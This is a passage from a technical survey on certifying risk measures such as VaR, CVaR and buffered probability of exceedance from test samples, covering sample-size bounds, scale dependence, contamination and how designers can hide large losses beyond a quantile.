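Pieces made in the same batch may not be independent. Suppose 2% of batches are entirely defective, and a tester takes about 30 pieces from each of ten batches. With probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, all ten batches are sound, and the tester sees about 300 sound pieces and wrongly certifies a defect rate of at most 1%. Those pieces provide only about as much information as ten independent trials. MIL-HDBK-17-1F warns against pooling batches indiscriminately and recommends testing more batches rather than more pieces from each. When batches differ noticeably, its methods assume normal distributions, so the guarantee is no longer distribution-free.

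The second assumption fails if the material is weaker in service than in the laboratory, so eCFR requires manufacturers to consider temperature and moisture where their effects are significant. It also permits higher design values if the manufacturer tests a specimen of each item before use, which removes the need to generalise from a sample.

Vincent and colleagues run their trials in simulation, so they have to assume that the simulator reproduces the real system exactly, which they acknowledge is never quite true. More trials cannot correct the resulting error, because they only make the estimate of the simulator's failure rate more precise. If the shift between the simulator and the real system is limited, the tester can allow for it by multiplying the bound on p by a suitable factor, as in the fourth section.

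### Replacing trials with proof

A tester can sometimes prove that a whole region of a computer program's inputs never causes a failure. Ray and Thakkar calculate how many trials this saves. Suppose a proof covers all inputs except a region R that has probability w in use. If p_R is the failure rate within R, the overall failure rate is w · p_R. To certify an overall rate of at most τ, the tester only has to show that p_R is at most τ/w, which takes about 3w/τ failure-free runs on inputs from R.

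| Probability w of the unproved region | Failure-free runs needed for τ = 10⁻⁹, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no proof) | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ or less | 0 |

The proof saves trials because almost all random inputs would otherwise land in regions where failure is impossible. But the tester needs a way to draw inputs directly from R, because drawing from all inputs and discarding those outside R would take about 1/w draws for each useful one.

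These savings come from a calculation rather than an experiment, but Ray and Thakkar also built a tool that alternates between proving and sampling. In one test, they used it to determine whether the rate of a rare event, about 0.0067, was above or below a given limit. The tool needed about 520 runs however close the limit was to the true rate. Plain sampling had not given an answer after 200,000 runs when the limit was within 0.0005 of the true rate.

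On 126 programs from a public collection, the advantage was much smaller. The tool found the exact failure rate for 59 of them, which sampling alone can never do, but it gave the narrower interval on only 64 programs, against 62 for plain sampling. The comparison somewhat favours plain sampling because its Wilson intervals, unlike the tool's intervals, did not have guaranteed confidence. The other 475 of the collection's 601 programs dropped out for reasons such as unsupported operations, a lack of variable inputs or excessive running time.

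The method also makes the certificate more dependent on the input distribution, which Ray and Thakkar assume is known exactly. Suppose the tester takes w to be 10⁻³ and completes 3 million failure-free runs. If inputs from R are ten times as common in use, the tester should certify a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, even if the proof and all the runs are correct.

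## How many samples does it take to certify a tail average or a buffered probability?

If losses have no known upper limit, no number of trials is enough to certify CVaR or bPOE for every loss distribution. A tester who knows an upper limit B can certify both, but the number of trials needed grows in proportion to B. Suppose the tester wants to show with 95% confidence that CVaR(0.01) is at most 20, and no trial produces a loss above 10. This takes about 30,000 trials if B is 1,000 and about 30 million if B is a million.

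### Why a sample cannot replace a support bound

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no method can give useful confidence intervals for the mean of every distribution. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, state the version that matters for certificates. If losses are non-negative but have no known upper limit, any valid upper bound on the mean is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ at every sample size, even if the tested system never incurs a loss.

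The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) adds a tiny probability of a huge value, and the same idea works for CVaR. Suppose a method gives a valid upper bound U on CVaR(α) for every non-negative loss with a finite mean. If we change any system so that, with probability ε < α, it loses M instead of its usual loss, its CVaR(α) is then at least εM/α, because the losses of M alone contribute that much to the average.

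In n trials of the changed system, no loss of M occurs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the data are then indistinguishable from data on the original system. Since U may be too low for the changed system with probability at most δ,

(1 − ε)ⁿ · P(U < εM/α) ≤ δ,

where P refers to samples from the original system. This holds for every M, so (1 − ε)ⁿ times the probability that U is finite is also at most δ. It holds for every ε too, however small, so U is finite with probability at most δ.

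For example, a million trials have a 99% chance of missing a loss that occurs once in 100 million uses. If that loss is 10 billion, it adds 10,000 to CVaR(0.01). It barely changes VaR(0.01), which becomes the original system's VaR at a very slightly smaller tail level. The hidden loss affects bPOE even more. Once εM reaches the threshold v, the mean is at least v and bPOE is 1, so a distribution-free certificate for bPOE must be at least 1 with probability at least 1 − δ.

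Assuming that the variance or a higher moment is finite doesn't help unless the tester also knows a bound on it. The tester can't get that bound from the sample, which may miss a rare component that makes the moment arbitrarily large, as *Moment-Orthogonal Quadratic-Envelope E-Processes for Anytime-Valid Location Inference* (2026) points out for fourth moments. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) also concludes that the tester must know a bound on some moment in advance.

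The impossibility applies only to upper bounds on CVaR, because a lower bound needs only a known minimum loss. Without a known maximum loss B, a test can therefore show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Two bounds that use B

Brown published a bound for CVaR in 2007 that applies to continuous losses between two known limits, A and B. Let Ĉ(α) be the CVaR of the sample, treated as if it were the whole distribution. As restated by Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, Brown's result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

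CVaR(α) ≤ Ĉ(α) + (B − A) · √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)).

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives a bound that needs only the upper limit B and holds even if the loss distribution has atoms. The bound follows from the DKW inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of a loss above any level exceeds the observed fraction by at most d = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

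The worst distribution within these limits takes a fraction d of the sample from its lowest losses and moves it to B. CVaR is monotone, so the true CVaR cannot be higher than the CVaR of this distribution. If d is below α, the worst α of its outcomes consists of the fraction d at B and the worst α − d of the sample, which gives

CVaR(α) ≤ [d · B + (α − d) · Ĉ(α − d)]/α.

Pariente and Indelman put the bound in this form, while the original is a weighted sum of the gaps between sorted losses. If d is at least α, the whole tail is at B, so the bound is B. The tester therefore learns nothing from the bound until n exceeds ln(1/δ)/(2α²). For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 14,979 trials. A finite bound on VaR(0.01) takes only 299 and does not require B.

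The same formula can allow for an imperfect simulator. If the simulated and real distribution functions differ by at most g at every loss level, Pariente and Indelman add g to d. B must then cover both simulated and real losses. For α = 0.01, a gap of 0.005 raises the minimum number of trials from 14,979 to 59,915. With a gap of 0.01, the bound is B regardless of the number of trials.

In experiments, Thomas and Learned-Miller found that their upper bound was significantly tighter than Brown's in most cases. Brown's margin is a fixed share of the range, even when the sample CVaR is already close to B. With 10,000 samples and α = δ = 0.05, the margin is 20% of the range. For uniform losses between 0 and 1, Brown's bound is then typically about 1.18, which is worse than the trivial bound of 1, while Thomas and Learned-Miller's is about 0.986.

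Brown's bound is better when the tail average is small compared with B, as is usual in safety testing, where the worst possible loss is far above most observed losses. In the same setting, the newer bound places 24% of the tail at B, and for losses between 0 and 1 Brown's bound is lower whenever Ĉ(0.05) is below about 0.17. The newer upper bound depends on B but not on the smallest possible loss. The published paper mistakenly claimed that it does not depend on B and so does well when B is large and rarely reached. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*.

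Brown's margin grows like 1/√α as α falls, while the weight on B in the newer bound grows like 1/α. With the same 10,000 samples but α = 0.01 instead of 0.05, the newer bound would give only B, and Brown's margin would be 45% of the range.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

When large losses are rare, the tester needs far fewer trials with the method from the first section, which fixes t in advance and bounds CVaR(α) by t + E[(L − t)⁺]/α. The tester only has to bound the mean of the excess (L − t)⁺, which lies between 0 and B − t.

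The choice of bound for this mean makes a large difference. Bates and colleagues describe several, starting with the simplest form of Hoeffding's inequality, which adds (B − t)d to the average excess in the sample. That margin is the same whether the excess is usually large or almost always zero. The resulting CVaR bound is again no better than B until the tester has 14,979 trials.

A sharper form of the inequality takes the size of the mean into account. Let r be the mean excess divided by B − t, and x the sample average divided by B − t. For any x below r, the probability of a sample average this low is at most exp(−n · h), where

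h = x ln(x/r) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − r)).

The tester takes the largest r for which this probability is still at least δ. If no loss exceeds t, then x = 0 and the probability is (1 − r)ⁿ. The bound on r is therefore 1 − δ^(1/n), the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound after a failure-free test, and

CVaR(α) ≤ t + (B − t)(1 − δ^(1/n))/α.

For α = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and t = 10, the certificate takes these values:

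| Trials, none with a loss above 10 | B = 100 | B = 1,000 | B = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 306 | about 299,000 |
| 10,000 | 12.7 | 39.7 | about 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.03 | 10.3 | 310 |

The same trials certify that VaR(0.01) is at most 10 in every cell of the table. The CVaR certificate grows linearly with B even though no trial came near B.

No method can avoid this growth. Suppose a system loses B with a probability p slightly below 1 − δ^(1/n), and nothing otherwise. As long as p is at most α, its true CVaR is pB/α. The system has no losses in n trials with probability slightly above δ, so a method that gives a bound below pB/α after n zeros would be wrong about this system with probability above δ. After n zeros, the formula with t = 0 gives the lowest bound that avoids this error for every such p.

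The three methods need very different numbers of trials before they can give any bound below B, even with the most favourable data:

| Method (δ = 0.05) | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance, sharper Hoeffding bound | 59 | 299 | 29,956 |
| Brown | 410 | 2,048 | 204,718 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 600 | 14,979 | about 150 million |

The DKW-based bound remains much looser in larger samples. If a million trials produce no loss above 10 and B is a million, the DKW-based bound is about 122,000, compared with 310 for the fixed-threshold bound. The gap arises because the DKW-based method places 0.12% of the probability at B, while the fixed-threshold method places only 0.0003% there.

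A confidence band that narrows in the tail would reduce this difference, but only up to a point. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) proves that, for large n, any 95% band valid for all distributions must allow a probability of at least 1/n at arbitrarily large losses in about 86% of samples or more.

The ideal t is VaR(α), which the tester doesn't know. The tester can estimate it from a separate set of trials and leave those trials out of the certificate, or divide δ among several values of t and use the lowest resulting bound. A poor choice of t makes the certificate looser but not invalid.

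If some losses exceed t, the size of the excesses matters as well as their number. For bounded losses that are not pass/fail, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas based on betting. For each candidate value r of the mean, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the next observation will be below r. If r is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the money reaches 1/δ, the tester can rule out r and every larger value. The gambler can bet more when the observations vary little, so the bound adapts to their variance.

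Bates and colleagues estimate from simulations that about 10,000 samples are enough to bound a mean of around 0.001 to within 10%. An excess that is zero in almost every trial needs more samples, because it behaves more like a pass/fail loss. With a failure rate of 0.001, 10,000 trials produce about ten failures, and the exact 90% upper bound is then 0.00154, which is 54% above the true rate.

### Assumptions that can replace B

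Some losses have no credible maximum. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the usual assumptions behind finite-sample methods for means: bounded support, control of the variance, or a condition on the tail.

A limit on the second moment is enough for a CVaR certificate. Suppose the tester knows that the mean of the squared excess over t is at most s², and has shown that losses exceed t with probability at most p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean excess is at most s√p, so

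CVaR(α) ≤ t + s√p/α.

For s = 10, t = 10 and α = 0.01, the assumption alone limits CVaR to 110, because the worst 1% of outcomes can contribute a mean excess of at most s√α. If no loss exceeds 10, the certified bound falls to 27.3 after 10,000 trials and to 11.7 after a million. The excess term shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, compared with 1/n under a support bound.

Bates and colleagues use a different assumption, a limit c on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a non-negative variable, the probability that the sample average is at most x times the true mean is then no more than

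exp(−n(1 − x + x ln x)/(c² + 1)), for x between 0 and 1.

The bound on the mean is finite only if n is above (c² + 1) ln(1/δ), where c is the coefficient of variation. The excess over a high threshold is usually zero, so its c is large. If losses exceed t in 1% of uses and the excesses are exponentially distributed, c² + 1 is 200. A 95% bound is then finite only with at least 600 trials, and with 10,000 trials it is 48% above the sample average.

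When c is unknown, Bates and colleagues suggest trying several values or estimating it from the sample. Using the estimate was reliable in their simulations, whereas a bound based on the normal approximation failed far too often for heavy-tailed losses. But estimating c gives up the guarantee, since the sample may contain none of the rare losses that would make c large.

Light-tail assumptions are stronger still. A loss with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if E[exp(λL)] is at most exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2) for every λ, which makes its tail fall at least as fast as a normal tail. For positive λ, Jensen's inequality shows that exp(λ · CVaR(α)) is at most the average of exp(λL) over the worst α of outcomes. That average is at most E[exp(λL)]/α. Choosing the best λ gives

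CVaR(α) ≤ μ + σ√(2 ln(1/α)).

At α = 0.01 this is 3.03σ above the mean, compared with 2.67σ for a normal loss. The tester needs trials only to bound the mean, since the assumption about σ determines everything else. If σ is wrong, the certificate may be wrong by any amount.

Results about how fast an estimate converges do not always provide a certificate. For sub-Gaussian losses and the somewhat heavier-tailed sub-exponential ones, *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) limits the probability that the sample CVaR is too high, but a certificate must limit the probability that it is too low. The paper's bounds also contain constants that depend on the unknown density near VaR, though its VaR bounds need no assumption about the tail. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) extends the CVaR results to heavy-tailed losses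 with a bounded moment, using an estimator that truncates large observations.

Bartl and Eckstein (2026), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, constructed an estimator whose error shrinks at the best possible rate. They split the sample into blocks, compute CVaR in each, and keep the overall estimate near the middle of the block values. They simulated a million samples, each of 3,250 Pareto losses with index 2.2. For CVaR(0.1), 13,637 of the ordinary estimates were off by more than 1, compared with 1,568 of the new ones. The largest ordinary estimate was 98.98, and the largest new one was 7.83.

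Bartl and Eckstein's theorem requires the tail to have a finite variance and VaR to change smoothly for tail levels between α/2 and 2α, with a limit K on its slope. The second condition excludes distributions with a gap near the quantile, like the ten-outcome system of the first section. The error bound contains both K and the standard deviation of the estimation problem, so a tester would have to know limits on both to get a certificate. With the constants in the proof, 95% confidence at α = 0.01 would take more than 7.5 million samples, although they expect much better constants are possible.

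### From an estimate of bPOE to a certificate

As noted in the first section, the natural estimate of bPOE is too low on average. Mafusalov and colleagues show that this bias shrinks as the sample grows and that the estimate converges to the true value. With n samples, however, the estimate is zero with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the exceedance probability.

Suppose losses are exponentially distributed with mean 1 and the threshold is 5. The probability p that a loss exceeds the threshold is 0.0067, and bPOE is 0.018, but the bPOE estimate from 100 samples is zero 51% of the time. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 444 samples. In general, it takes about ln(20)/p samples, so a threshold that losses exceed once in 100,000 uses would need about 300,000.

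An estimate above zero also fails as a certificate, because in large samples its error is approximately normal and centred on zero, so the estimate falls below the true bPOE about half the time. Adding a multiple of the standard error gives an approximate upper bound, but no guarantee for any particular sample size.

For rare events, Mafusalov and colleagues suggest fitting a normal distribution, or shifting the observed losses upwards and reweighting them to correct for the shift. In the exponential example, shifting can reduce the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to about 108. But to compute the weights, the tester must know the density of the losses, including in the tail beyond the observed losses.

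A fixed threshold gives a certificate directly. For any t below v, bPOE(v) is at most E[(L − t)⁺]/(v − t), so a bound on the mean excess is again all the tester needs. If no loss exceeds t in n trials, then with probability at least 1 − δ

bPOE(v) ≤ (B − t)(1 − δ^(1/n))/(v − t).

With t = 10, v = 20, B = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.030 after 10,000 trials and 0.0003 after a million, while the natural estimate is zero in both cases. Certifying that bPOE(20) is at most 0.01 takes 29,657 trials, the same number as certifying that CVaR(0.01) is at most 20.

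A tester can also obtain a bPOE certificate by inverting CVaR bounds. Liang and Luo (2023), in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures*, show that for bounded losses, one distribution within the DKW limits is the worst case for every monotone risk measure. This distribution is the sample with a fraction moved to B, as in the derivation above. The resulting CVaR bounds therefore hold at all tail levels simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester finds the smallest α at which the CVaR bound is at most v. If the bounds hold, CVaR(α) is at most v, so bPOE(v) is at most α.

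The tester can avoid the wide DKW margin by using CVaR bounds that are each valid at a single tail level, because the bounds do not all have to hold at once. Bates and colleagues prove this for decreasing functions in general, and it applies here because CVaR falls continuously as the tail level rises. Suppose the tester chooses the smallest tail level above which every CVaR bound is below v. This level can be smaller than the true bPOE only if the bound at the true bPOE is below v. The true CVaR there is v, so that bound would be false, which has probability at most δ.

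Inverting the bound with t fixed at 10 gives a much smaller certificate for bPOE(20) than inverting the DKW-based bound. After a million trials with losses between 0 and 10, and with B = 1,000, the DKW-based certificate is between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on how many losses are close to 10. With t fixed at 10, the certificate is 0.0003, the same as the direct calculation gives.

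## How much does each guarantee depend on the loss scale and on the size of extreme losses?

VaR and the exceedance probability depend only on the order of the losses, so they give the same guarantee whether a tester records losses in dollars, in logarithms of dollars or as severity grades. CVaR and bPOE also depend on the distances between losses, so a change of scale can reverse which of two systems looks safer. A very rare and very large loss can change CVaR by any amount but usually has little effect on VaR. VaR is therefore less sensitive to errors in the data, but a designer can hide large losses beyond the quantile.

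### Changing the scale

Let g be a continuous, strictly increasing function that gives each loss a new label, for example g(L) = log₁₀(1 + L). The relabelled loss g(L) exceeds g(z) exactly when L exceeds z, so

P(g(L) > g(z)) = P(L > z).

The exceedance probability therefore stays the same as long as the tester relabels the threshold too, so the VaR of the relabelled loss is the relabelled VaR.

*Quantiles Equivariance* (Hosseini, 2010) shows that this equality can fail if g jumps. Suppose L is uniform between 0 and 1, and g adds 5 to every value from 0.5 upwards. The median of L is 0.5, and g(0.5) is 5.5, but the median of g(L) is 0.5 under the definition used here for VaR. Applying g to a certified bound still gives a valid certificate, though the bound may be looser, because a certificate only has to be an upper bound and, for any g that never decreases, g(L) exceeds g(VaR(α)) with probability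 at most α. This covers the common case where a tester groups losses into a few broad grades.

The order-statistic bound on VaR has the same property, since relabelling doesn't change which loss is the fifth-largest. Formulas that interpolate between two observed losses don't have this property. For example, Hosseini takes the median of ten earthquakes by averaging the middle two. Averaging their shaking amplitudes gives 179,352, but averaging their magnitudes, which are logarithms of the amplitudes, and converting back to an amplitude gives 178,692.

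CVaR follows only changes of unit and origin, g(L) = aL + b with a > 0. Two of the coherence axioms guarantee that it follows these. To see that no other continuous increasing g works for every loss, suppose a system loses y with probability p < α and a smaller amount x otherwise. With w = p/α, its CVaR(α) is (1 − w)x + wy. If relabelling and taking CVaR can be done in either order, then

g((1 − w)x + wy) = (1 − w)g(x) + w·g(y)

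for all x < y and all w between 0 and 1, which means that g is a straight line.

A CVaR certificate can still be converted in one direction under some nonlinear, increasing changes of the loss scale. If g is such a change, the CVaR of g(L) is the average of g(VaR(u)) over u from 0 to α. When g is concave, as the logarithm is, this average is at most g(CVaR(α)) by Jensen's inequality. A tester can therefore convert a CVaR bound in dollars into a valid bound on the logarithmic scale, but not the other way round.

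bPOE is the inverse of CVaR, so applying the same transformation to the loss and the threshold is guaranteed to leave bPOE unchanged only if the transformation is a change of unit, origin or both.

### A reversed ranking

In a new example, systems A and B both lose nothing in 99% of uses. In the other 1%, A always loses 10, while B loses 1 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise. The table compares them on the original scale and after replacing L with log₁₀(1 + L).

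| | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR(0.01), original scale | 10 | 10.9 | A |
| CVaR(0.01), logarithmic scale | 1.04 | 0.47 | B |
| bPOE at a loss of 5, original scale | 0.020 | 0.022 | A |
| bPOE at a loss of 5, logarithmic scale | 0.013 | 0.004 | B |
| VaR(0.005), original scale | 10 | 1 | B |
| VaR(0.005), logarithmic scale | 1.04 | 0.30 | B |
| Probability of a loss above 5, either scale | 0.01 | 0.001 | B |

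A loss of 100 counts 100 times as much as a loss of 1 on the original scale, but less than seven times as much on the logarithmic scale. B's rare large losses therefore no longer outweigh its many small ones after the change to the logarithmic scale.

The VaR ranking depends on the tail level instead. Below α = 0.001, VaR is 100 for B and 10 for A, so A is safer by this measure on both scales.

The CVaR ranking can reverse because the VaRs cross. If one system's VaR is no higher than the other's at every tail level below α, its CVaR(α) is no higher on any increasing scale. If each system has the lower VaR at some of those levels, which one has the lower CVaR(α) depends on the scale. A scale that rises steeply between 1 and 10 favours B, and one that rises steeply between 10 and 100 favours A.

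### Scores and severity grades

Losses measured in money have a meaningful scale, because an insurer that pays 100 once has paid as much as one that pays 1 a hundred times. Many other losses have no unit that adds up in this way. For example, a reviewer may grade the harm from each use of a system from 1 to 5, where the order of the grades is clear but the distances between them are set by convention.

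Suppose that in its worst 1% of uses, one system always causes harm of grade 3, while another causes grade 2 three-quarters of the time and grade 5 the rest. Their CVaRs are 3 and 2.75, so the second looks safer. If the reviewer had numbered the same grades 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the CVaRs would be 100 and about 2,508, and the first would look safer. Averaging the numbers 1 to 5 assumes that one grade-5 harm and two grade-2 harms are together as bad as three grade-3 harms, which few people who write a severity scale intend.

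A CVaR certificate for a loss measured in grades is only as meaningful as the spacing between the grades. If a team can justify the spacing, for example by estimating how much harm each grade represents, the certificate limits the average harm of the worst outcomes. Otherwise, a statement such as "harm above grade 3 occurs in at most 0.3% of uses" is safer, because it depends only on the order of the grades. Pass/fail losses avoid the problem, because any increasing relabelling of two values only changes the unit and origin.

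The choice of scale also affects how strong a CVaR certificate looks. In the previous section, 10,000 trials with no loss above 10 gave a bound of about 30,000 on CVaR(0.01) when no loss could exceed a million. On the logarithmic scale, the same method gives a bound of 1.19, which corresponds to a loss of about 14.5. Both certificates are correct, but a system can satisfy the second certificate even if its CVaR in the original units is close to 30,000.

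One can certify the CVaR of a score such as L/(1 + L), which never exceeds 1, even when the loss L has no known maximum. However, that certificate does not bound the average loss.

### Are quantiles the only measures that ignore spacing?

Essentially no measure can reflect the whole tail, as CVaR does, while using only the order of the losses. Chambers (2009) proved this in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, and Bellini and Peri (2022) state the theorem for bounded losses in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*. Under the theorem, a measure must be a quantile if it never falls when losses get worse, satisfies a mild continuity condition, and is ordinally covariant, meaning that transforming the losses by any continuous, strictly increasing function transforms the measure by the same function. The largest possible loss counts as a quantile, as the limiting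 case of α = 0.

Chambers's proof begins with a system that has only two possible losses, x and y. Some relabelling leaves x and y in place but moves every other value. This relabelling doesn't change the distribution, so it can't change the measure's value, which must therefore be x or y. As the larger loss becomes more probable, the measure switches from the smaller loss to the larger one at some probability α. This α is the same for every pair of losses, because a relabelling can turn any pair into any other.

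Monotonicity extends the result to a general bounded loss. Raising every loss above some level z to the maximum, and every other loss to z, gives a two-valued loss that is at least as bad as the original. If P(L > z) is below α, the measure of the two-valued loss is z, so the measure of the original loss is at most z. Lowering losses in a similar way shows that the measure is at least z when P(L > z) is above α. Only a quantile satisfies both conditions. When the quantile is not unique, the continuity condition determines which end of the interval of quantiles the measure takes.

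Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, needed only one condition for measures that depend on the loss distribution alone. When losses are relabelled by a continuous function that never decreases, even one that merges different losses, the measure must be relabelled by the same function. The other properties follow from this condition. They also show that no measure can meet the condition for every increasing relabelling if jumps are allowed.

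Rostek's *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* models people who judge each action by a quantile of its possible outcomes. At one extreme, they choose the action whose worst outcome is best.

Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, treat ordinal covariance as a matter of degree. For each measure, they find the set of continuous increasing relabellings that it follows. The larger the set, the less the measure depends on the scale. The table gives some of their results and the result for CVaR derived above.

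| Measure | Relabellings that it follows |
|---|---|
| VaR, largest possible loss | All |
| Quantile whose tail level changes at a loss of 10 | Those that leave 10 in place |
| Mean, CVaR | Changes of unit and origin |
| Standard deviation | Changes of unit |
| Entropic risk measure, (1/γ) ln E[exp(γL)] | Changes of origin |

The second row suggests a compromise for severity scales. A rule can be stricter about losses above 10 than about smaller ones without quantifying how much worse the larger losses are. The team only has to agree on which threshold matters.

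### A small probability of a huge loss

Distances between losses matter most when one loss is far from the rest. The previous section's impossibility proof used such a case, in which a small fraction ε of a system's outcomes changes to a huge loss κ. Statisticians call this contamination. Shapiro and Li prove that for any coherent measure ρ that depends only on the loss distribution,

ρ(contaminated loss) ≥ (1 − ε)·ρ(original loss) + εκ.

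However small ε is, a large enough κ therefore raises the measure by any desired amount. The setting is a probability space without atoms, but the loss itself can have atoms.

For CVaR, the proof uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which defines CVaR as the minimum over t of t + E[(L − t)⁺]/α. For a mixture of two distributions, this expression at any fixed t is the weighted average of its values for the two parts, so the mixture's minimum is at least the weighted average of the two separate minima. Here the parts are the original distribution and a constant loss of κ, whose CVaR is κ. Every other measure covered by the theorem is the largest of a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail levels, so the inequality holds for it too.

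The next table shows the effect on a standard normal loss with ε = 0.001.

| | No contamination | κ = 1,000 | κ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR(0.01) | 2.33 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Probability of a loss above 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00235 | 0.00235 |
| CVaR(0.01) | 2.67 | 102 | about 100,000 |
| bPOE at 3 | 0.0035 | 0.47 | 1 |

As in that proof, VaR moves only as far as the original VaR at a slightly smaller tail level, here (α − ε)/(1 − ε), or about 0.009. The underlying property, which Bellini and Peri call "locality", is that probability can move among the losses above a quantile, or among those below it, without changing the quantile.

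However, VaR is not always this stable. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, point out that VaR is continuous only where the quantile curve has no jump. For example, a system that loses 1,000 with probability exactly 0.01, and nothing otherwise, has a VaR(0.01) of 0. If the probability rises to 0.010001, VaR(0.01) becomes 1,000. CVaR(0.01) is 1,000 in both cases.

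### Is insensitivity to the tail a defect?

Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some researchers regard CVaR's sensitivity as an advantage, because it accounts for possible large losses. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) develop this argument in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, where they argue that the usual definition of robustness, due to the statistician Frank Hampel, is unsuitable for measuring risk.

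Hampel's definition of robustness requires that a small change in the loss distribution has only a small effect on the estimates computed from samples. Under the usual measures of distance, moving 0.1% of the probability counts as a change of at most 0.001, however far it moves, so two distributions can be very close and have completely different tails. A risk measure that meets Hampel's definition can barely respond to that difference, even though it is often important for measuring risk.

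Krätschmer and colleagues instead use distances that also compare the average of |L|ᵖ under the two distributions. Their index of robustness is 1/p, where p is the lower limit of the powers that make a measure robust. The index is at most 1 for any convex measure that depends only on the distribution. CVaR and the ordinary mean both reach this maximum, so replacing VaR with CVaR loses some robustness but not all of it.

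If errors change the recorded losses by an average of d, CVaR(α) changes by at most d/α, because at worst all of the change is in the tail. With α = 0.01, an average error of 0.02 changes CVaR by at most 2. VaR has no such bound, and in the example with a loss of 1,000, changing one use in a million changes the losses by 0.001 on average but changes VaR by 1,000.

Cont, Deguest and He (2011), in *Loss-based risk measures*, study measures that ignore gains, and find that these too cannot be both convex and robust in Hampel's sense. They conclude that the choice between the two properties depends on how the measure will be used. A clearing house that frequently recalculates the deposits it requires from traders may prefer a robust measure, because the deposits would otherwise fluctuate too much. Convexity may matter more for deciding how to spread investments.

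The direction of a data error also matters for a safety certificate. If a faulty sensor records a huge loss that never occurred, a CVaR certificate becomes too high, which is wasteful but not dangerous. If the sensor cannot record anything above 50, a real loss of 10,000 appears as 50 and the CVaR certificate may be far too low. A VaR certificate below 50 usually changes little with the first fault. The second does not affect it, because the certificate does not limit how large the losses above it can be.

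### Designing a system to meet the limit

The comparison so far takes the system as given, but Embrechts and colleagues argue that firms choose their positions to lower whichever risk measure the regulator uses. They therefore study an investor who minimises VaR or CVaR under an assumed model, and ask how much the measure can change if the true model is slightly different. If it increases a lot, the investor holds too little capital even though the model was nearly right.

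As a simplified case, suppose a designer can shift losses between situations but cannot reduce the mean loss below 20, and no loss can exceed 1,000. To minimise VaR(0.01), the designer puts a loss of 1,000 in exactly 1% of uses, which leaves a loss of only 10.1 in each of the others and makes VaR 10.1. If the large loss actually occurs in 1.01% of uses, VaR is 1,000. To minimise CVaR(0.01), which can never be below the mean, the designer makes every loss 20, so there are no large losses whose probability the designer could misjudge.

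In the financial problems that Embrechts and colleagues solve, an investor must raise a fixed sum by taking on losses at market prices. Without a limit on losses, the investor can make VaR as low as desired by arranging a gain in most cases and an enormous loss in the rest, so no best position exists. If losses are capped and VaR cannot be reduced to zero, the best position loses the maximum with probability α and a fixed smaller amount otherwise. Under mild conditions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can then make VaR jump. Embrechts and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the strategies that large banks used before the 2008 financial crisis failed. Those strategies relied on small estimated probabilities of default.

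Because prices vary between situations, the positions that minimise CVaR can also combine a small loss with a rare maximum loss, but CVaR includes the maximum loss in its average. If the maximum loss is 1,000, an error of 0.01 percentage points in its probability changes CVaR(0.01) by at most 10.

The result in favour of CVaR is conditional, because when losses have no limit, a best position under CVaR exists only if no situation's price exceeds 1/α times its probability. Like VaR, CVaR can be fragile when losses are unbounded and the true model may have a much heavier tail than the assumed one. Embrechts and colleagues warn that if the mean loss may be infinite, minimising CVaR can be as problematic as minimising VaR.

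A safety margin can fix part of the problem with VaR. In one case where the loss has a maximum, Embrechts and colleagues minimise the highest VaR over all models close to the assumed one. This removes the jump, but the best position still has a small probability of a large loss.

The margin for sampling error in a VaR certificate has a similar effect if the tester uses trials that played no part in the design. As with the defective ceramic pieces in the fifth section, a designer who wants to pass a test of 1,000 trials about 95% of the time has to reduce the probability of the large loss to about 0.002. The system is then no longer on the edge of failing, but the loss in those 0.2% of uses can still be any size.

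A CVaR limit can also allow extreme harms to grow if the loss is a score with a maximum. Suppose every harm of 100 or more scores 100. Replacing harms of 100 in 0.1% of uses with harms of a million in 0.09% of uses then lowers the CVaR(0.01) of the score from 10 to 9.

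## Can a certified value be checked against later outcomes?

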